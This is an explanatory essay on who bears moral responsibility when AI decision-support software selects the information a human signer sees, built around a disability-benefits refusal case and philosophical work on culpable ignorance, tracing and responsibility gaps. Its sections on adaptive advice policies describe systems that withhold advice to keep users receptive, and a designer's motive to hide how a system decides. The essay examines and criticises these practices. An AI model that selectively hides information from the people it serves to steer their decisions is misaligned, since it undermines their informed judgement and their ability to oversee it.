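# Who is responsible when an AI system selects the information behind a human decision

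## How an AI system shapes a decision that a person signs

Decision-support software gathers, sorts and interprets information for a person who then makes a decision. Judges in several US states read computed risk scores before they rule on sentences and parole, radiologists look at scans on which a program has marked suspicious regions, and some recruiters choose from applicants whom a program has already ranked. Each of these outcomes is a formal decision, meaning that it takes effect because a person with the authority to make it approves or signs it. That person is the signer. Often the signer has seen only what the software showed her. When the decision turns out to be wrong, someone has to work out whether the signer, the organisation that installed the software, or the people who designed it should answer for it.

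### The claims case

Suppose a man applies to a public agency for a disability benefit, and his file holds twelve documents. The agency uses a system bought from a software firm to pick out the documents most relevant to each claim. For this claim, the system shows the benefits officer four. She reads them, finds too little evidence that the man is unable to work, and signs a refusal. One of the eight documents she did not see is a letter from a specialist that would have changed her mind.

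The officer is the signer. The agency is the deployer, meaning the organisation that installs the system and sets the signer's working conditions, such as how many claims she must close in a day or whether she has time to open a full file. The software firm is the designer, since its staff chose the system's objective, training data and rules. The system's curation policy is the rule it uses to pick documents, whether a programmer wrote the rule down or a learning algorithm derived it from past claims. These roles can overlap. An agency that builds its own software is both deployer and designer, and an agency that asked the firm to cap the display at four documents has made a design choice even if nobody there wrote any code.

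The case stipulates that the letter would have made a difference, though real disputes seldom settle that question. It leaves open why the system passed over the letter, whether the screen showed the officer that eight more documents existed, and whether she could have opened them. Those details matter a good deal for blame.

### Ways of shaping the decision

The system in the claims case filtered the documents, removing some from view. A ranking system would have kept all twelve within reach and put the letter eleventh, where an officer with ten minutes for the claim would probably not get to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives internet search engines as the everyday example, because the order of the results influences what people see. A system could also summarise the file, and the specialist's finding that the man cannot stand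 for more than ten minutes might then reach the officer as "some mobility problems". Or it could compute a score, say 31 out of 100 for likely eligibility, or recommend an action outright ("refuse"). Finally, a system can withhold information or advice because its policy predicts that the signer will decide better, or faster, without it.

None of this is harmful in itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 empirical studies, and in many of the diagnostic ones software narrowed the clinician's search and the clinician made the final decision. In one, a program compressed about an hour of a newborn's brain recording into roughly five seconds of sound, and listeners detected the presence of seizures about as accurately as experienced neurophysiologists who read the full recording. The eleven studies of administrative and documentation work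 are closest to the claims case. In all of them a person reviewed and signed off the software's draft or suggestion, but only four measured the quality of the output against a correct answer. The review also found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

A recommendation seems to affect the signer differently from plain information. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, distinguishes between how well a person can tell a signal from noise (sensitivity) and how much evidence she requires before she reports a signal (the criterion). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that a recommendation shifts the criterion. In its example, a system suggests a match to a forensic analyst, which changes how much evidence she treats as enough and so the kind of errors she makes. Two analysts can therefore reach the same conclusion in quite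 different ways. If the benefits officer's screen had displayed "refuse", she might have needed less evidence from the four documents before she agreed.

A system that only supplies information can still shape a person's judgement. In *Owning Decisions*, the philosopher Zeiser (2024) distinguishes prescriptive systems, which suggest a course of action, from descriptive ones, which only inform, and argues that descriptive systems carry value judgements too. Somebody had to decide what the system should detect, which data to collect and how to structure them, and what standard of fairness to apply, if any. The claims system is descriptive, since it recommends nothing, but it still needs a criterion for which documents are "most relevant". If the firm trained it on the documents that past officers cited in their decisions, it will favour whatever those officers tended to cite, and perhaps few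 of them cited specialists.

### Why a designer would hide information on purpose

The letter could have been left out by mistake. A designer can also have a good reason to hide information, because people do not always use extra information well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows formally that an additional informative signal never lowers the expected quality of a perfectly rational person's decision. But some people neglect correlation, meaning that they treat two overlapping sources as independent, and in some conditions an informative AI signal makes their decisions strictly worse. Suppose the officer has read the family doctor's report and the system then shows her a score computed largely from that report. If she treats the score as a second opinion, she counts the report twice.

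An adaptive advice policy builds this sort of consideration into the software. It is a curation policy that predicts how the signer will react to advice and shows or withholds the advice accordingly. In its simplest form it needs three estimates, which a designer can draw from records of past decisions: how often the signer is right on her own, how often she follows advice, and how likely the advice is to be right on the claim at hand. Call these h, f and a. If the system hides the advice, the expected accuracy is just h. If it shows the advice, the signer follows it some of the time and falls back on her own judgement the rest of the time:

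accuracy if shown = f × a + (1 − f) × h

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) apply the same mixture to sequences of decisions in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. They model a person's actions as the recommended policy with weight θ, which they call the adherence level, plus her usual practice with weight 1 − θ.

Suppose the benefits officer follows advice 90% of the time and is right 70% of the time when she decides on her own, whether or not she has seen advice. On one claim, the system's advice has a 60% chance of being right. Showing it would make her chance of being right 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.61, which is worse than 0.70, so the policy hides the advice. On another claim, the advice has an 85% chance of being right. Showing it would make her chance of being right 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.835, so the policy shows it.

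Subtracting h from the formula gives the gain from showing the advice, f × (a − h), which is −0.09 on the one claim and +0.135 on the other. The follow rate f changes the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. So as long as accuracy is the only concern and f is the same for good and bad advice, the policy only has to depend on whether the advice is more accurate than the officer, however often she follows it.

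How often an expert follows advice affects whether a system should show it once the time spent considering the advice is counted. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) adds a penalty α for each piece of advice that contradicts the expert's first judgement, because experts spend time reconciling the two. In the notation above, the system should show advice only if f × (a − h) is greater than α. If α is 0.05, the officer still sees the advice that is right 85% of the time, because the gain is 0.135. The system would hide that advice from an equally accurate colleague who follows advice only 30% of the time, because the gain would be 0.045. Two officers handling the same claim would then see different information because one follows advice more often, a reason unrelated to the claimant.

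This result depends heavily on the assumption that the officer follows good and bad advice equally often. Suppose instead that she accepts correct advice 95% of the time and wrong advice only 40% of the time, and is still right 70% of the time when she rejects advice and decides on her own. Showing her the weaker advice, which is right 60% of the time, now gives an accuracy of 0.60 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70) + 0.40 × (0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.76. That is higher than the 0.70 she achieves alone, so hiding the advice was a mistake. A policy that underestimates how well the signer can tell good advice from bad will withhold information she would have used well.

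Real follow rates vary. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had doctors diagnose patients with help from a simulated assistant and report their trust in it after every case. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, against 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. The groups were small (20 doctors per condition), but the differences are large, and a single follow rate f averages over them. The researchers could not accurately infer trust from the interaction record alone, which is normally all a deployed policy would have.

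### Published policies

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built and tested an early policy of this type. Participants estimated how likely a criminal defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. After each participant's first estimate, a learned policy decided whether to show an algorithm's estimate, and the participant could then revise. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 earlier human predictions, each labeled by whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person. The policy thus estimates whether a is greater than h for a given case and first estimate. It contains no follow rate, as expected from the algebra above for a policy without a cost term.

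In the experiment that followed, 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, made 54,800 predictions. The learned policy showed the algorithm's estimate in 37.0% of its cases, and that estimate was better than the participant's first guess in 37.5%. The policy was right to show or hide the estimate 74.1% of the time. In the group that always saw the estimate after making their own, showing it was right 42.0% of the time. The effect on final predictions was smaller. On a score where 1 is perfect, participants reached 0.781 with the learned policy, 0.770 when they always saw the estimate after making their own, and 0.719 with no advice. The algorithm alone scored 0.801.

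Two other results matter more for responsibility than the headline score. First, participants accepted advice about 73% of the time under the learned policy, but only about 30% of the time when advice always appeared. Good timing explains only part of that difference, because participants accepted 68% of advice shown at random moments at roughly the same frequency. Showing advice less often seems to have made it more persuasive, so a designer who hides some advice probably gains influence through the rest. Second, the mix of errors changed. With no advice, participants wrongly flagged 52.6% of the defendants who went on to comply and missed 36.3% of those who did not. Under the learned policy, they wrongly flagged 22.9% and missed 51.4%. Choosing to detain fewer harmless people and release more risky ones is a value judgement, and participants shifted towards that choice without anyone asking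 them to consider it.

A recent disclosure policy comes closer to the claims case because it deals with information in general. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) collect decisions on each case from at least two people, one who saw the information and one who did not, because nobody can make the same decision both with and without it. They then train a model to predict the error rate under each condition. The value of the information for a kind of case is how much it lowers the predicted error rate. If the information can be disclosed in at most, say, 30% of cases, the best policy discloses it where its value is highest and never where its value is zero or negative.

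The tests show why a designer might want selective disclosure. In a task of sorting fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, people who saw a model's prediction for every email did worse (about 76% correct) than people who never saw one (79%). Selective disclosure at the 30% budget reached about 81%. With larger budgets, accuracy fell slightly below 79%, because the policy began to disclose predictions that it wrongly estimated would help. On blurred images, however, full disclosure raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%.

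They also ran two live studies with 545 participants, comparing their policy with people who decided for themselves when to ask for help. On images the policy did better (80% against 77%). On emails there was no significant difference, and participants followed unrequested information less often than information they had asked for (85% against 96%). This is some evidence that letting the signer decide when to ask, an option the benefits officer may not have had, reduces accuracy only slightly on certain tasks.

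Two features of this design would matter a great deal in the claims case. The policy calculates the value of information for an average decision-maker, so it does not distinguish between an officer who reads specialists' letters closely and one who skims them. It is also designed to reduce the error rate over many cases. If letters of this sort have on balance confused officers in the past, the policy will hide them, even when a particular letter would have led to the right answer. The policy can therefore work as its designers intended and reduce wrong refusals overall, yet still lead to a wrong refusal in an individual case.

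Giacchetta and colleagues treat the information as a single block to show or hide, whereas the claims system had to choose four documents from twelve. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models that kind of choice, with an algorithm that reveals only some features of a case. It mainly finds that the right selection depends on how the reader interprets it. Simple selection rules do nearly as well as the best possible ones if she takes each revealed item at face value. If she also asks why she is seeing these items and not others, the best rules become complicated and can confuse a reader who doesn't ask. A benefits officer who assumes that the other eight documents were unimportant is interpreting the selection in this second way, which the firm may never have planned for.

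Some policies withhold advice in one case so that the user will be more receptive in later ones. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a user whose willingness to follow advice drops each time the advice confirms what she would have done anyway. The system tracks this willingness and stays silent in familiar situations so that the user will still listen in hard ones. In a simulated run of 100 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time under this policy, 85% when advice was always on and 77% when it was always off. The model assumes that the advice is never wrong, and the study had no human participants, so the figures illustrate how the policy works but give little evidence of its effect in an office. Under such a policy, a claimant's file could contain less information because the system is saving the officer's attention for somebody else's claim.

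A system can also withhold advice simply because the signer is unlikely to accept it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes the first version of a system that Wolczynski and colleagues later refined. That version offered advice only if it estimated at least a 50% chance that the person would accept it. Under such a rule, an officer with a record of dismissing specialist evidence would stop receiving advice based on it, which is the advice she most needs. The 2024 version instead compares the expected loss from showing advice with the expected loss from hiding it, so very valuable advice can still reach a stubborn expert.

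A system can also adapt to a person by changing what it recommends. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when people follow recommendations only in part, the best recommendation can differ from the best decision. Suppose the ideal course for a claim is to order a second medical examination and wait for the result, but the officer tends to close claims before results arrive. A system that accounts for her habit might recommend a quick phone call to the specialist instead. She would then see the advice that works best given her habit, which may differ from the course the system rates as best. They also report an industry example from other researchers' work. In Alibaba's warehouses, changing the recommended box size for orders where the packer had more than a 50% chance of overruling the system cut non-compliance by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Srinivasan and Thomason changed the explanations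 but not the advice. Their assistant gave reasons in favour of its diagnosis when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced misplaced reliance by up to 38%.

Much depends on whether the signer knows that the system gives advice on some claims and not others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studies arrangements in which users are told how the system decides when to advise, and then see it advise in some cases and not in others. The concern is that users who react badly to this may become less receptive to the advice they do get, which would offset part of the benefit of advising selectively. That would give a designer a motive not to tell users how the system decides. But when the system gives no advice on a claim, an officer who has not been told this cannot know whether it had nothing to add or had advice but didn't give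 it.

### Three senses of responsibility and two conditions

Asking whether the officer is "responsible" for the refusal combines several questions. Zeiser, building on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, separates three of them.

Someone is accountable for a decision if it is fair to blame or sanction them for it. In the claims case, the question of accountability arises when the agency considers reprimanding the officer, or when the claimant decides whom to pursue for compensation.

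Answerability means being able to explain and justify a decision, and being open to demands to do so. The claimant can ask the officer why his specialist's opinion had no effect on the decision. She can explain how she weighed the four documents, but she can't answer his question unless she knows how the system chose them.

A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's own value judgements. Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who cares about diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. Her choice reflects those values when she reads every application herself, but if she accepts a ranking without understanding what produced it, her choice reflects weightings she never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. Similarly, if the claims system favours recent documents over specialist ones, the refusal rests on a view about evidence that the officer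 never adopted and might well reject.

Not everybody accepts the threefold division. The philosopher Angela Smith holds that answerability is the only kind of responsibility, and some scholars of public administration treat answerability as part of accountability, since a parliament or court that can demand reasons can often impose penalties too. Zeiser replies that the three questions can have different answers. A manager may take the blame for an employee's decision. Somebody who relied carelessly on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for the carelessness. I think the claims case supports him, at least in that the officer could be a fair target for a reprimand over a refusal that she can't fully explain.

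One precondition for blame, the control condition, is that the person could influence the outcome. The officer met it in one respect, because she could have declined to sign, or asked for the full file if the system allowed that. But she had no influence over which four documents appeared. The firm's staff did, and so did the agency if it set the cap at four, although neither handled this particular claim.

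The knowledge condition, which philosophers call the epistemic condition, requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The officer knew that she was refusing a benefit but did not know that a specialist had written in support of it. Whether this excuses her depends on what she ought to have checked. The designer's position is nearly the reverse, since the firm may know from testing that its policy drops an important document in some share of files but know nothing about this claimant.

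The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a further condition, that the person was free to choose. Nobody forced the officer to sign, so responsibility in the claims case depends on control and knowledge.

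## What the signer must know and control to be blamed

The benefits officer did not know about the specialist's letter when she refused the claim, and ignorance is ordinarily an excuse. Suppose a man at a gym presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses a case like this to identify four things a person may need to be aware of before blame is fair: what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives open to them. The officer was aware of most of this. She knew that she was refusing a disability benefit, that a wrong refusal does serious harm, and perhaps that she could have postponed the decision. But she thought she was refusing a claim with thin evidence. She did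 not know that the file supported the claim, which is what made refusing it wrong.

### Ignorance that is the person's own fault

Ignorance excuses less, or not at all, when the person is at fault for being ignorant. Holly Smith (1983) calls the earlier fault a benighting act, an act or omission that later leaves a person without the knowledge she needs. In an example Talbert (2013) adapts from Smith, a doctor gives the wrong treatment, believing it is the best one. Whether she is to blame for the treatment depends partly on whether she is to blame for that belief, as she might be if she had stopped reading medical journals. The officer's benighting act could be skipping the training day on the new system, or never asking how it picks documents.

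Smith sets out three classical positions on whether culpable ignorance excuses a later wrong act. On the Conservative position it is no excuse, on the Moderate position it is a partial one, and on the Liberal position it is a full one, so the person deserves blame only for the benighting act that caused the ignorance. If two officers skip the same training day and only one later handles a file with a missing letter, they deserve the same blame on the Liberal position. An agency that reprimands only the officer whose claimant appealed has taken one of the other two positions, probably without realizing it.

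It is harder to say when a benighting act is culpable. The philosopher Gideon Rosen holds that people have procedural duties to inform themselves, such as reading the sign above the button, but he doubts that we can often blame anyone for neglecting them. His argument, which Michael Zimmerman first advanced in 1997, is a regress. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy only if her ignorance is culpable. Nobody can choose beliefs at will, so her ignorance is culpable only if it came from an earlier culpable act or omission. That act or omission was culpable only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance of its wrongness was culpable in turn. The chain can end only in an act or omission that she consciously believed, all things considered, was wrong. If the officer skipped the training because she honestly thought it a waste of time, then by Rosen's argument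 she is not to blame for skipping it or for the refusal.

Most philosophers think the argument proves too much, but they disagree about where it fails. Some deny that the belief has to be conscious at the time. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds it the wrong food seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking about the allergy. Alexander Guerrero holds that awareness of a risk of doing wrong can be enough. William FitzPatrick thinks ignorance is culpable when it results from vices such as laziness or incuriosity and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better, given her abilities and circumstances. Neil Levy objects that someone who doesn't regard her incuriosity as a vice has no reason, from her own point of view, to correct it. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that accounts like Rosen's rely on too narrow an idea of control.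 Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes the main dispute as one between volitionism and attributionism. Volitionists hold that ignorance is culpable only if the person was aware that she had to inform herself better. Attributionists hold that it is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern.

Guerrero's reply matters most for signers, because many of them are aware of a risk. An officer who knows that a program chose four documents from a longer file knows that the choice may be wrong, even if she doesn't believe that it is wrong in this case or that signing would be a moral failure. Rosen's argument excuses her despite her knowledge of the risk, which is a reason to think that he requires too much awareness for blame.

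### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming someone for a present act because of a past one. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) give the standard case in *The Truth about Tracing*. Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. His reflexes were too poor to avoid the accident, but he is still responsible because he controlled whether he drank and knew, or should have known, what drinking might lead to. So tracing requires an earlier moment when the person had control and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

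Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, doubts that such a moment exists in many cases where we blame people. In his best-known example, Jeff notices at fifteen that rude boys seem popular with girls and trains himself to be rude. In middle age, rude by habit and without reflecting on it, he lays off long-serving employees in a cruel way. If habit has taken away his control, we can blame him only by tracing the layoffs back to his choice at fifteen, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen them. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

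Fischer and Tognazzini question whether Jeff has lost control, since we normally assume that rude people can rise above their rudeness. Their main reply is that the outcome need not be described so finely. At fifteen Jeff could not have foreseen "firing these employees on this day", but he could have foreseen "treating some people badly because of my character", and they think that this is enough. Shabo (2014) challenges this reply in *More Trouble with Tracing*. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, offers two other strategies against Vargas and argues that a closer look at the knowledge condition makes tracing much less problematic.

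A broad description of what the officer could foresee seems right, up to a point. When she skipped the training, she could not have foreseen this claimant or this letter, but she could have foreseen that she might miss something the system left out. The description can be too broad, though. Every official can foresee on her first day that some claimant will suffer from some mistake of hers, and nobody thinks this makes her blameworthy for all her mistakes. The foreseeable outcome has to be the kind of harm that the earlier choice made more likely. If the training covered only passwords and printing, skipping it did not make the refusal more likely.

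### Van den Hoven's argument from dependence

Some signers could not have checked the system, however conscientious they were. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 1998 that such people are not morally responsible for the harm that results when they act on its errors. Rooksby reconstructs this argument and then argues against it in *How to be a responsible slave* (2009).

1. The user is epistemically dependent on an expert information system. She has good reason to think the system reliable on some matter and cannot judge that matter herself.
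2. She also works in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche. Nobody can follow everything the computers are doing. She must decide quickly, without help from outside. The system may contain errors, from ordinary bugs to a mistaken model of the world. As a result, she cannot use the normal ways of testing an expert, such as questioning him.
3. A person in this position has no real choice about believing the system. People cannot decide at will what to believe, and her training has taught her to treat its picture of the situation as accurate. Van den Hoven calls her epistemically enslaved.
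4. She therefore doesn't know the grounds for what she accepts as true, and so lacks intellectual autonomy.
5. Without those grounds she can neither decide for herself what to do nor fully justify it to others. Both abilities are part of being a morally autonomous person.
6. Only a morally autonomous person can be morally responsible, so she is not responsible for a disaster that the system's error led her into.

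The argument fits an air traffic controller better than a benefits officer. The controller has seconds to decide and may have no way to find out what the radar has missed. The officer could judge the specialist's letter if she had it. She depends on the system only to tell her which documents matter, and access to the full file would end that dependence. She also has time to telephone the specialist. If the agency takes that time away, it creates one of van den Hoven's conditions itself.

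Van den Hoven did not want dependence on a system to excuse users completely. In the abstract of *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* he warns of users whose "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp" and proposes a remedy he calls meta-task responsibility. The political theorist Robert Goodin distinguished a duty to ensure that a task gets done from a duty to ensure that no harm is done in the process. Van den Hoven adds a prior duty to ensure that conditions allow both. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) gives the example of someone who must make a payment correctly on Friday. Before then, she and others whose actions affect her must make sure that she will be able to. Likewise, a user who knows she will have to rely on a system should look into whether it is acceptable before she starts, with an effort proportional to the harm a wrong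 output could do. Because she has this earlier duty, her dependence on the system when she makes the decision is at most a partial excuse.

The remedy is a kind of tracing, and it avoids part of Vargas's difficulty because the earlier duty is explicitly about the later risk. The remedy works only if the user has some way to inquire. Sattlegger and colleagues apply it to the risk model that the Dutch tax authorities used on childcare benefit applications from 2013 to 2019. The officials who reviewed flagged applications saw a risk score but no reasons for it, and the researchers found no documentation that anyone had given these officials the chance to examine the system beforehand. They therefore assign the central meta-task responsibility to the developers and senior management.

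### Rooksby's reply

Rooksby's first objection is that epistemic enslavement is very common. She depends on her mechanic, the makers of her power tools and her glasses, and cannot check any of them properly. Apart from the fact that the expert is a computer, enslavement is ordinary dependence plus time pressure. If that removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we normally think.

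Her second and more serious objection is that dependence does not destroy autonomy. She borrows L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. A controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear may still believe what she sees, but act on the system's report because it is usually more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, the controller can argue that it was rational to defer, but not that she was compelled.

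A user who could not avoid believing what a system told them can still be morally responsible, because they often have a choice about what to do with that belief. Rooksby takes van den Hoven's own example of French police officers who shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Even if the officers had to believe the listing, they chose to shoot, and they presumably had less deadly options. She concludes that they are answerable for what they did with the false information, but leaves open whether they deserve blame.

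The officer had fewer choices than the police. If the law requires a refusal when the evidence is insufficient, a false picture of the evidence leads almost directly to the wrong decision. Rooksby's point then applies to the officer only if she could have done something short of refusing, such as asking the claimant whether he had seen a specialist. Rooksby accepts that a user may have no real choice when a system leaves no reasonable alternative.

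Rooksby also thinks that van den Hoven's remedy puts too much on individuals. Each employee can reasonably be expected to look after her own skills and plans, but making sure that the equipment works and that colleagues do their part is the organisation's duty, which it can assign to particular people. An ordinary official cannot find bugs that the designers missed, which Rooksby calls the Demandingness Problem. Some of the information in the system also comes from people, so a junior employee might have a duty to detect false information from her own superiors. Rooksby calls this the Source of the Error Problem.

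She thinks the organisation should assign supervisory duties according to what works and what is fair, give the staff who receive them extra time, and train everyone better. Because people are rarely under time pressure all day, they can use quieter periods to look for oddities in the system and report them, through an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints office if necessary. This is more realistic than asking every official to audit software. The officer still has a smaller duty to speak up when she notices that documents are missing.

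### Explaining the recommendation but not the omission

Many systems now recommend a decision as well as supplying facts. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued in 2022 that a signer who cannot see why a system made its recommendation often does not meet the knowledge condition. They want a person in the loop for the sake of accountability, because a designer may not be to blame for failing to foresee a particular bad output. In their example, a manager named Herbert follows the ranking of an accredited hiring system, which places April, a Black applicant, low because of a hidden bias. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for discriminating. If the system had shown that her university and postcode weighed heavily, he would at least have had grounds for suspicion.

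They then consider a case where Herbert and the system disagree. He has put April among his top three on good but inconclusive grounds, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with her profile soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so they think his choice will be arbitrary either way. If a signer can use an unexplained recommendation responsibly only when it matches what she would have done anyway, it is of little use to her.

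This second argument seems weaker than the one about hidden bias. If Herbert knows from past results that the system is right more often than he is, deferring to it isn't arbitrary, just as it isn't for Rooksby's controller. But he still couldn't tell from a good track record whether this rejection is discriminatory.

Baum and colleagues want explanations that give the information that counted for and against the recommendation, how much each piece weighed, and which pieces cancelled or changed the weight of others. Suppose the system's data show that April's mother paid a bribe to get her into Yale. The bribe might cancel the value of the degree, count against April's character, or both. If Herbert is told only that the system would have recommended her but for the bribe, he can't tell which effect it had, and he may agree with one and not the other. A complex model may contain nothing that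 looks like a reason, so Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves similarly on similar cases and taking the reasons from that.

Suppose the claims system recommends "refuse", with the explanation that the family doctor's report describes mild pain, a physiotherapist recorded steady improvement, and no document says the man can't work. The officer checks each point against the four documents and finds it accurate. If the recommendation was computed from those four documents alone, the explanation is complete and faithful even though it doesn't mention the letter. The officer has no disagreement with the system to resolve, because her view and its recommendation are based on the same partial file. By Baum and colleagues' standard, she still lacks access to her decision under the description that matters.

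If the system had used all twelve documents to compute its recommendation, the letter might have appeared among the reasons, with a low weight that the officer could question. Even then, a short explanation could leave it out. Baum and colleagues recommend showing only the most relevant reasons at first and the rest on request. This is sensible for a busy reader, but the first explanation is then also a selection, and it can leave out documents that the model wrongly treated as unimportant.

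A list of the eight omitted documents by author and date would probably help the officer more than a better account of the recommendation, since an entry like "consultant rheumatologist, March" would make most officers look again. If thousands of documents were omitted, a list would be useless, and she would need to know the selection rule and how often it misses something important. Baum and colleagues say that explanations make the knowledge condition easier to meet but do not always guarantee it. Their argument supports explaining omissions as well as recommendations.

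### The view that the signer is always responsible

Many people would find this too lenient, holding the old view that a tool changes how easily people do something but not who is responsible for it. Babushkina defends a version of this view for AI in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. She argues that decision-makers have an obligation to evaluate the reasons on which they act. Unlike people held at gunpoint or caught in a hurricane, those who use AI remain free and can get access to the relevant information. They may even be blameworthy for letting their own knowledge deteriorate. Babushkina makes an exception for people who were intentionally deceived or forced.

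This view is persuasive where the signer is a professional. By signing, she tells the claimant that a competent person has considered his case, which he cannot check himself. If relying on software were a full excuse, officials would be safest learning as little as possible about it. Blame also gives her a reason to be careful, as Baum and colleagues point out in arguing for keeping a person in the loop. An officer who finds that she cannot vouch for a decision can usually decline to sign it.

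But professionals rely on other people's work all the time, and we don't blame a doctor who prescribes correctly from a blood test when the laboratory has secretly swapped the samples. We do expect her to explain what she did, tell the patient and help put it right. This suggests that signing always makes the signer answerable, but her accountability depends on whether her reliance was reasonable. Babushkina's argument depends on the decision-maker being able to get the relevant information, and in some versions of the claims case she can't.

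### Four versions of the claims case

Suppose first that the letter was one click away. The screen displayed "showing 4 of 12 documents", and the officer did not open the rest. She is blameworthy for the refusal, mainly because she refused for lack of evidence, which gave her an obvious reason to look at the documents she hadn't read. Van den Hoven's proportionality test supports the same conclusion. If the other eight documents take ten minutes to read, and reading them would overturn one such refusal in forty, then preventing one wrongful refusal takes about 400 minutes, less than a day's work. On Rosen's view she would be excused if it never occurred to her that she should look, which is hard to accept of someone whose job is to weigh evidence. She would be considerably less blameworthy if the agency had told her in its manual that the hidden documents were duplicates.

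If the system removed the letter without trace and presented the four documents as the whole file, she is not blameworthy. She had some control, since she could have declined to sign, but she had no reason to decline and no way to discover that she should. Rooksby, following the philosopher Ronald Milo, holds that ignorance excuses a person who could not have avoided the act given her ignorance and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The officer meets both conditions. She would be blameworthy if one of the four documents mentioned a referral to a specialist, because she would then have had evidence of a gap, and missing it would be her own failure of attention. In either case she owes the claimant an explanation and a prompt reopening of his claim.

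The version with the quota is harder. The full files were available, but the officer never opened them because she had to close forty claims in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes. Nobody can fairly blame her for not reading all forty files, because she did not have time. But if reading four documents and writing the decision takes ten minutes, she had 80 spare minutes a day, enough to read the rest of the file on eight claims. The obvious ones to choose were the refusals for lack of evidence. So she deserves some blame for never opening any, and for not reporting the problem if there was a safe way to report it. Most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota. A quota of forty-eight claims would leave no spare time, and she would then be to blame only for not reporting the problem when she safely could. Organisations often set quotas without working out how much time the quotas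 leave for each case.

Finally, suppose she knew before she started that the system dropped documents, and took the post anyway. Her blame can be traced back to that choice only if the choice was culpable, and accepting a job in a flawed office usually isn't. Somebody else would probably have filled the post, perhaps with less knowledge of the defect. She could, however, foresee that some claimant would lose a benefit because a document was missing. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, foreseeing the harm under that broad description is enough to avoid Vargas's problem.

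She can be blamed for what she did afterwards. Each time she signed a refusal for lack of evidence, she knew that the evidence might exist and that the system might have dropped it. She did not need an audit to learn this, so Rooksby's Demandingness Problem does not excuse her. For those who think a background belief is enough, it also matters little whether she was thinking of the defect as she signed. If she took precautions, such as asking claimants about missing evidence before refusing them and telling her managers about the defect, she did what she reasonably could, and a wrong refusal that still got through would not be her fault. If she took no precautions, she is more blameworthy than in any of the other versions, even though she could not see the letter, just like the officer whose system removed it without trace.

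## Is there a responsibility gap when a person decides?

When the claims system removes the specialist's letter without trace, the benefits officer is not to blame for the refusal. The claimant has still lost money that he had a right to, so he will turn to the agency and the software firm. If they also have good excuses, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, though someone ought to be responsible for such a serious harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

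### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for the things they make and use. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what a lit candle can do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. With a complicated machine, an operator who has read the manual knows what the machine will do, so she controls it and is responsible for how she uses it. This reasoning is harder to apply to a machine that learns, because nobody can write down in advance exactly what it will do.

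Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* quotes his argument that once a weapon has learned enough from its surroundings, its programmers can neither control nor predict the results, and so cannot be responsible for them. Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what she did and what followed from it.
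2. A learning system gets its rules from data or experience, so its programmers and manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The person who puts the system to use (for Sparrow, a military commander) cannot predict or control this either.
4. The system cannot be responsible itself.
5. Such systems sometimes cause harm for which someone ought to be responsible.
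6. So there are harms for which someone ought to be responsible and nobody is.

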